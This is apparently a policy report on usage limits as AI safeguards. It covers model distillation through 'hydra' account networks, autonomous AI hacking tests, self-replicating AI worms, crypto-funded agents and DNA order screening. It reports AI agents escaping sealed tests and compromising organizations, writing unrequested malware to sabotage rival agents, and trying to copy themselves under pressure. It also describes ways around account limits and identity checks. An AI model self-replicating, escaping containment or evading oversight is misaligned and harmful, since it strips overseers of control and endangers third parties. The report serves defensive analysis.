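In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests across networks of accounts. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans.

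The table shows how many accounts each campaign would have needed to finish in 30 days, calculated from Anthropic's totals for the three companies and for Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts needed at 100 requests a day | Accounts needed at 10 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | About 1,130 | About 11,300 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | About 4,330 | About 43,300 |
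| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 9,600 | 96,000 |

A limit of ten requests a day would frustrate most programmers but still let 500 accounts collect everything DeepSeek allegedly took. A useful training set can be even smaller. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train an Alibaba model. One account could collect that many in 50 days at 100 a day.

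Individual requests also look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which a business customer might send. The company recognized a campaign when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. A limit that counts each account separately cannot detect this pattern.

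Slowing the collection still has some value, because models become outdated quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If collecting the data took two years, the developer would be copying an obsolete model. But banning an account does not take back the answers it has already received, and the developer can train on them repeatedly.

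### The dispute over distillation

In a letter about Alibaba that followed in June, Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind against the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

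China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims the next day as unfounded and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting in Chengdu, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

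The two sides largely agree about distillation itself but disagree about using it on a competitor's model without permission. The US agencies call the technique legitimate and useful, and Anthropic notes that leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build rivals.

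Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained models on the answers of American models. This is good evidence that the practice is common. The documents do not confirm the number of fraudulent accounts, which comes from Anthropic. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

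A provider's terms may allow a bank to send a request but forbid a rival AI company from sending the same words. Such terms are hard to enforce because the provider has to work out who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

### A break-in for $168

Copying a model takes many requests, so the number of requests rises with the harm, but a cyberattack can do great damage with little usage.

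The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into it without human help. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and the testers had not planted a route for the models to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

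The conditions favored the models. The institute switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. The result shows how little computing such an attack needs when a model is capable of it and safeguards don't block it, but it doesn't show that a customer with the public version could break into a real company.

A monthly limit of $500 per programmer on AI agents would cover almost three break-ins at the median cost. A limit on the rate of spending would do no better, because an alarm set to catch the accounting agent's mistake would not go off during the break-in. The quickest run cost about $9.40 an hour, while the accounting agent spent money more than 5,000 times as fast. The provider could cap each account at $45, below the cost of the quickest run, but many long programming jobs would also reach that cap,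 and a user with four accounts could still spend $180.

The damage from a break-in has no fixed relation to these sums. Uren cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which he doesn't connect with AI, cost the British economy £1.9 billion.

Providers therefore also rely on safeguards that examine what a request is for. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In a preliminary assessment before Astra's release, the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and it expanded its testing of the model's safeguards.

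Usage limits can support such safeguards by restricting how often someone can try to get past them. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. If each account is limited to ten attempts, someone with one account has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. Someone with 20 accounts can make 200 attempts, which raises the chance to about 87%. The true odds are probably worse for the provider, because real attempts are not independent and people learn from refusals.

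### Models with no provider in between

The developer of an open-weight model cannot count requests or ban users, because users run their own copies. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. Their hardware limits how fast the model runs, but they can buy or rent more. A company that rents out computers could set its own limits, but a user could avoid them by switching to another company.

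Providers' limits on a dangerous ability therefore work only until an open-weight model has the same ability. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. Its later comparison, covering progress up to February 2026, found a shorter lag. The institute cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

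GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the older lag of 6 to 10 months still applied, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between March and July 2027. This is a rough guide at best, because the lag could be shorter, as the later comparison suggests, or longer, if the newest abilities depend on computing power that developers of open-weight models lack.

In the June letter, Anthropic argued that Alibaba's distillation campaign would help Chinese companies reach Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability sooner. It had argued in February that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing them would spread dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. Reuters notes, however, that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

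Even a temporary limit can help if people use the time well. With six months' warning, software companies can repair many of the flaws that the new models find. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview to allow for such repairs.

### Identity checks

Providers can make accounts harder to obtain by asking for a phone number, a payment card, an identity document or a live face scan. These checks work well against someone who wants a few extra accounts for free, but less well against an organized business that sells access.

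Uren describes such a business, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian of the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. Intermediaries sell people in China access to American models and have found ways around each kind of check. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Customers share accounts, which spreads the cost. If an account costs $50 to set up and 25 people share it, each pays $2.

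Low prices suggest that the checks have not made access scarce. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Sellers can offer this discount partly because they use free credits for new accounts and sell users' conversations as training data. Some also charge for a leading model and supply a cheaper one, so genuine access may cost more than the reported prices.

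Anthropic announced in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes fraudulent users exploited most. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and produced more exchanges in about six weeks than the three earlier campaigns combined. Stricter checks did not stop large-scale copying, though they may have reduced it. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting campaigns it would once have missed.

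Uren expects the sellers to adapt to any restriction short of a ban. The US government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and lifted them by June 30. Uren thinks those controls would probably have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the models, but only because they kept almost everyone from using them. He sees more promise in penalties against particular companies, although the government had just held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

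### Limits pooled across linked accounts

A provider that can tell which accounts belong together can give them one shared limit. If it links all 20,000 accounts in the earlier example, their combined allowance falls from 2 million requests a day to 100.

But the provider has to link nearly all of the accounts. If it misses 10% of them, the remaining 2,000 can still send 200,000 requests a day and reach 16 million in 80 days. If it misses 1%, reaching 16 million would take more than two years. The user also has a reason to open another account each time the provider bans or links one.

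Providers can also hurt genuine customers by wrongly linking or flagging their accounts. Thousands of students at a university may share an internet connection and a payment method, and a pooled limit of 100 requests would make the service useless to them. The US agencies suggest looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A start-up that has just launched a popular product could match both descriptions. Resellers make it harder to tell abusers from genuine customers because they mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

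Pooling accounts within one company also doesn't stop users from going through other companies. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switched automatically when one route was blocked. The agencies therefore want these businesses to share information about suspicious accounts. The Market Access Rule requires a US stockbroker to limit a customer's total exposure across all the exchanges it gives that customer access to. AI models have no comparable intermediary that every request passes through.

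The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. This could reduce the benefit of a campaign even if the provider can't find all of the accounts involved. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

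### Tiered access for risky abilities

A provider can reserve a dangerous ability for customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, instead of limiting how much everyone can use it. As long as the safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.2, hold, an attacker gains little from extra accounts, because 20,000 public accounts give no more access to Mythos 5.2 than one does. The provider can also examine a few hundred organizations far more carefully than millions of ordinary customers.

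Evidence on how well this works is limited. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, so vetting the official partners did not keep others out. The Zero Energy test doesn't help here because the institute had switched the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. This shows that Anthropic catches some misuse, but a provider cannot count the cases it misses.

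Other developers can also copy the public version's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Safeguards against hacking questions don't prevent this, because a developer can learn a great deal from answers to ordinary programming problems, and programming skill also helps with hacking.

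Vetting can also exclude defenders. The security staff of a small hospital may need to find flaws in their own network but lack the time or credentials to qualify for the model reserved for vetted users. If an open-weight model later matches that model's abilities, attackers could have a capable tool with no safeguards while the hospital is still using the restricted public version.

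## Self-spreading programs and limits on how fast they spread

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. WannaCry's spread slowed sharply after a security researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before it ran. NotPetya, released the following month, had no such check and caused more than $10 billion in damage. In laboratory tests during 2026, AI models broke into vulnerable computers and installed working copies of AI models there, and some of those copies then did the same.

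Knight Capital's faulty orders came from its own router, so disconnecting the router would have stopped them. But disconnecting the first computer a worm infects does little to stop the worm once it has reached others, because each infected machine can infect more. The owner of the first machine has no authority over the rest, which may belong to thousands of people.

### The spread threshold

The outcome depends on how many further copies each copy makes, on average, before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases and call it *R*. The first copy makes *R* copies, those make *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first copy, is

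1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

This gives 2 copies at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. These totals are averages, so they are a weaker guarantee than a cap on payments. If the number of copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.9, about 2% of outbreaks will exceed 100 copies.

If *R* is above 1, an outbreak can grow until it runs out of targets, though it may die out early by chance. At *R* = 2, the tenth round of copying adds about 1,000 copies and the twentieth about a million.

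A rate limit changes *R* because

*R* = copies made per hour × hours before removal.

Suppose each copy infects two machines an hour and runs for ten hours before someone removes it, so *R* is 20. A limit of one new machine every 20 hours lowers *R* to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. A limit of one an hour only lowers it to 10, and the worm keeps spreading. Faster removal can also stop the outbreak, but at two infections an hour, staff would have to remove the average copy in under half an hour.

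A limit that leaves *R* above 1 can still give defenders more time. A worm that doubles every hour passes a million copies in 20 hours, while one that doubles every day takes 20 days. Many companies could install a security update in 20 days, but few could in 20 hours.

### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Britain, proposed a rate limit for worms. An infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. Limiting the rate of connections to new machines should therefore slow a worm and hardly affect ordinary work.

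Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version. It runs on each computer and controls what leaves:

1. The throttle keeps a list of the last five machines the computer contacted. Connections to those machines go through at once.
2. If the list has room, a connection to a new machine also goes through at once, and the throttle adds that machine to the list.
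3. Otherwise the connection joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connections waiting for one new machine.
4. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all further attempts.

The throttle delays connections before it blocks any, so a false alarm usually does little harm. A program that contacts eight new machines at once would wait about seven seconds for the last of them. In the normal use the researchers observed, the queue rarely held more than a handful of connections.

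They tested the throttle on two real worms, Nimda and SQLSlammer, and on a harmless test worm that they could set to different speeds:

| Worm | Connection attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.04 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
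| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

Automatic blocking matters at these speeds. SQLSlammer infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes in January 2003.

The throttle works best on the fastest worms. A worm that tries *v* new machines a second adds about *v* − 1 connections to the queue each second, so blocking takes roughly 100/(*v* − 1) seconds, or 100 seconds when *v* is 2. A worm that tries one machine a second never fills the queue and can try 86,400 machines a day. That is far slower than SQLSlammer, but it may be enough to keep *R* above 1.

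The throttle also has to be on most machines to slow a worm. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 computers and ran the test ten times at each level of installation. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on a quarter or half of the machines barely changed that time. With three-quarters protected, the worm reached about half of the network in the same period and had not reached all of it after 70 minutes. With all 16 protected, it did not spread.

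Partial installation worked poorly because the throttle stops a computer from passing the worm on but not from catching it. With 12 of the 16 machines throttled, the other four could keep trying every address on the network until someone switched them off. Their *R* stayed above 1, so the throttles delayed the worm's spread but didn't stop it. Partial installation had a larger effect on network traffic, which worms can raise enough to knock out other equipment. Traffic from the worm fell by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had the throttle, and by about 90% when three-quarters did.

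A throttle mostly protects people other than the computer's owner, which weakens the owner's incentive to install it, particularly if it ever slows legitimate work. Early trials on researchers' own machines brought no complaints, and a simulation with recorded office traffic produced no false blocks. Both tests were preliminary, and the company that built the throttle ran them.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

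WannaCry, which appeared on May 12, 2017, encrypted files on infected computers and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. It disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Estimates of its worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $10 to track infections. He learned only afterwards that each new copy quit if the address answered. The registration therefore worked as a kill switch for every copy that could reach the address. It did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted or protect computers whose networks blocked the connection, and altered versions without the check soon appeared.

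The worm's creators may have included the check to keep the worm inactive when researchers examined it in an artificial environment. Nobody designed the check as a safety measure, and defenders can't count on the next worm having a similar one.

NotPetya began in Ukraine on June 27, in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread quickly through company networks, including those of multinational firms with offices there. No single address could turn it off. Researchers found that a particular file kept NotPetya from encrypting a computer, but someone had to put the file on each machine in advance. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

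The difference between the two losses is a poor measure of the stop condition's value. NotPetya was built to destroy data, whereas some of WannaCry's victims could hope to recover theirs. NotPetya also hit several very large companies. Both worms used the same software flaw, and a security update for it had been available for months. Installing that update everywhere would have lowered *R* for both.

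### Tests of AI models that copy themselves

An AI model that copies itself has to do more than an ordinary worm. It must find a computer powerful enough to run it, gain access, transfer its weights (the large files of numbers that make up the model) and start the copy.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these skills separately with a set of tests called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

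Scores for individual steps can make self-replication look easier than it is. If a model must complete four steps and succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four about 13% of the time. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice, or would try to.

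In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model there. Some models refused in many of the runs, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count:

| Model | Successful runs | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
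|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, so their results measure how well they can install a model on someone else's computer. A Claude model would first have to steal its own weights to copy itself.

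The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended it.

A copy can try more than one target, so these success rates aren't values of *R*. At a success rate of 33%, a copy that finds four suitable servers makes 1.3 further copies on average, which is enough for growth. At 6%, it would need to find 17 servers to average more than one further copy. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few servers on the internet have the processors to run such a model. In their tests, the instruction named the target, so the model didn't have to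 find one.

The targets were also easy, each with one known type of flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

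A limit on outgoing data could slow the copying, because the model files are large. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. If a company allowed each server to send no more than 10 gigabytes a day to an unfamiliar machine, one copy would take 12 days instead of under an hour. The virus throttle would not help, because an agent that spends half an hour on one target makes few new connections. But AI companies routinely move large models and would need exceptions to the data limit. The limit would also miss cases like some of Palisade's tests, in which the agent downloaded the weights to the target from a public website.

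Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm that needs less from each machine. Its model runs on infected computers that have a suitable processor, and copies on weaker devices send their queries to those computers. In 15 seven-day tests, the worm spread to an average of 20 machines on an isolated network of 33, each with a common security weakness. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations.

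An ordinary worm carries attacks for a fixed set of flaws, so repairing those flaws stops it. This worm worked out an attack for each machine, and in tests it used three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Repairing a single flaw would therefore lower its *R* less than an ordinary worm's. It also runs an open-weight model, so AI companies' rate limits don't apply to it. However, it was much slower than SQLSlammer, and the researchers had not tried to hide its activity, so a network with active defenders might have caught it early.

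In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on even cheaper hardware, internet-connected household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, the larger model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

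Zhou and Freeman projected in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices running such a program to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, the program would take two months to spread from one device to a million. Defenders would have time to react, but many owners of cheap television boxes never update them, and nobody could switch off all the copies from one place.

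All of these programs make exact copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores a process in which a model instead writes the code and training material for a new model. Most of its experiments use tiny models with at most 1.2 million parameters. Exact copying would preserve a built-in stop condition like WannaCry's, but a process that rebuilds the model each time could lose it by accident, and the copies without it would keep spreading after the others stopped.

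### What AI systems have done without instructions

Palisade and the Toronto team told their agents to spread. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, although models' ability to self-replicate had risen steeply. Other researchers have provoked such attempts. In one 2025 study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

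In an Anthropic experiment reported in August 2026, AI agents wrote self-copying programs that nobody had asked for. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, several agents were working on the same virtual machine without knowing about each other. Each had been told to convert the same software into a different programming language, so they kept undoing each other's work. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to stop their rivals. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) also describes sabotage between the agents. Using self-copying code to stop rivals from changing files is a much smaller task than copying a model to a new computer.

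According to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), Claude models got onto the open internet during security tests and compromised three organizations. One model uploaded malware, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. This is evidence that containment can fail during a test, but not of self-replication, since the malware spread through downloads and the model itself stayed where it was.

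Some agents could spread without running their own model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that copies its instructions and memory to new computers but still pays a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model. These files are small, so they are easy to copy. But every copy depends on an account with the provider, which can stop the whole group if it can link the accounts.

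### Agents with cryptocurrency and smart contracts

An agent can spread by renting computers instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, an agent with $10,000 could run one copy for about nine months, or 278 copies for a day. Its spread ends when the money runs out, unless it earns more than it spends.

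Authorities can cut off money in a bank account by having the bank freeze it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency removes this control. Many separate computers keep the record of payments, called a blockchain, and no single operator can stop or reverse a transaction. Accounts are identified by strings of characters instead of people's names, so it may also be hard to tell that an AI agent owns one.

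A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. In most cases nobody, including its creator, can change or delete it afterwards. Marino and Juels imagine that an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Switching off the agent would not stop the contract, which could keep taking money from new victims.

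The argument is stronger for the contract than for the agent, because a large AI model is far too big to run inside an ordinary smart contract and still needs a computer whose owner can turn it off. Marino and Juels describe services that spread agents over a decentralized network of computers, which would make it harder to find an owner who could turn an agent off.

Companies that connect cryptocurrency to the rest of the economy still have some control over it. Exchanges that convert it into dollars can check customers' identities and refuse transactions. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can often freeze them. Marino and Juels warn that some exchanges and issuers enforce these checks poorly, so an agent could choose those.

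The real mishaps they list are more ordinary. One agent sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another into sending $100,000. A $1,000 transaction cap in the wallet software would have blocked both payments, though an agent that controls its own wallet could remove the cap. In an experiment at Alibaba, an agent began using computers to earn cryptocurrency without being told to. AISI found that newly published tools for financial agents increasingly let them move assets and trade, whereas earlier tools mostly let them read and analyze data.

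Marino and Juels propose testing agents' blockchain skills before release and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. Nobody can add a switch to a contract later, and an agent running a fraud would have a strong incentive to leave it out. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers could refuse to deal with contracts that lack one, which wouldn't stop the contracts but would make the proceeds harder for their operators to spend.

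## Which AI harms these limits could cover, and who disputes it

Engineered limits can cap what a company loses when an AI agent sends wrong payments or runs up a bill. They can make an AI-assisted break-in or biological attack less likely, but they don't cap the damage from one that succeeds. It is hard even to name a quantity a machine could count in order to limit the gradual loss of human control over AI. Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. Some expect ordinary safeguards to handle most of the risk, while others want laws that cap how powerful or independent AI systems may become.

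### Ten kinds of harm and the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions for a real cap to ten ways AI could cause harm. "Yes" means a known limit could meet the condition, "partly" means it would leave gaps, and "no" means none of the limits in these cases would meet it. The ratings are rough and assume that somebody has built the best available limit and connected it properly, which Knight Capital had not done.

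| Harm | Count tracks harm | Every action passes the limit | Limit acts in time | Harm stops with the action | Totals limited too | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong transactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | A bank or broker can refuse an order before it goes through, but its limits don't cover other firms. |
| Runaway spending | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | A budget that the software checks before each purchase caps the bill, unless the agent can pay another way or leaves rented servers running. |
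| Data destruction | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | One request can delete everything, so protection comes from delayed deletion and separate backups. |
| Correlated trading | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | An exchange can pause a falling share for everyone, but nobody counts one model's orders across all firms. |
| Computer intrusion | No | No | Partly | No | No | A break-in can cost less than ordinary programming work, and stolen data stays stolen. |
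| Self-copying agents | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | A limit stops the spread only if each copy makes fewer than one further copy on average. |
| Help with biological weapons | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | A supplier can refuse to make dangerous DNA, but an outbreak would continue after the supplier stopped. |
| Mass persuasion | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | A company can count messages but not changed minds, and tiny effects add up over millions of users. |
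| AI speeding up AI research | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Data centers can meter computing power, but better methods achieve more with the same amount. |
| Gradual loss of human control | No | No | No | No | No | Each transfer of authority to an AI system may be sensible, and no meter adds them up. |

When harm continues after the action stops, a limit can still reduce the number of times it starts:

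expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a system and 10% of them succeed. A filter that lowers the success rate to 1% reduces the expected number of successes from ten to one, but the remaining success can do as much damage as any of the ten would have.

This report has no case of gradual loss of control, but limits on payments show how it might happen. A company might let an agent approve refunds up to $50, then raise the maximum to $500 after a year without trouble, and later to $5,000. Each increase has good evidence behind it. But after several years the staff who used to approve refunds have left, and nobody remembers how to do the work without the agent, even though the cap on each refund has worked perfectly throughout.

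### Screening orders for DNA

A person who gets advice on biological weapons from an AI model still needs physical materials. Many laboratories order custom synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check an order no matter where the buyer got the idea. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on it.

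Screening software compares the sequence a customer orders with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. Both checks happen before the supplier makes anything, just as an agent's budget is checked before each call.

On November 5, 2026, the White House made this kind of screening a condition of federal research money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and report flagged orders to the authorities. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy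 takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027.

The previous rules date from 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, screening was to start with sequences of 200 nucleotides and move to 50 in October 2026. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the White House missed that deadline by 15 months. The largest change is that NIST, the US standards agency, will now set the standards and test the screening software. The old system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organizations.

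The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the laboratory and so bypass the suppliers' checks. Machines sold under the new rules must refuse any job that approved software has not authorized, except for limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules don't apply to the many machines already in use (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it.

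Private buyers are a larger gap. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and the 2025 order had aimed to bring such work under the rules. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening and may be able to undercut competitors that do.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also quoted by 王, worries that a buyer could evade the 50-nucleotide threshold by dividing an order among suppliers. To catch this, suppliers would have to compare orders with each other. Users of AI models get around account limits in much the same way, and the remedy is similar. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone, so screening covers only some of the routes to a dangerous pathogen.

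US rules also cover only part of the world market. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, though some others may screen without announcing it. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and argues that partial coverage can work if attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. The US government's public list of approved suppliers will reveal some of this, though a supplier missing from the list may still screen.

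Congress could extend the requirement to all US suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. The idea has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter for mandatory screening signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of companies that make DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that a US requirement could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would want to keep selling to American customers.

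### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could instruct it to nudge millions of users toward a political opinion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But such experiments usually require participants to discuss a chosen topic, which ordinary users are free to avoid.

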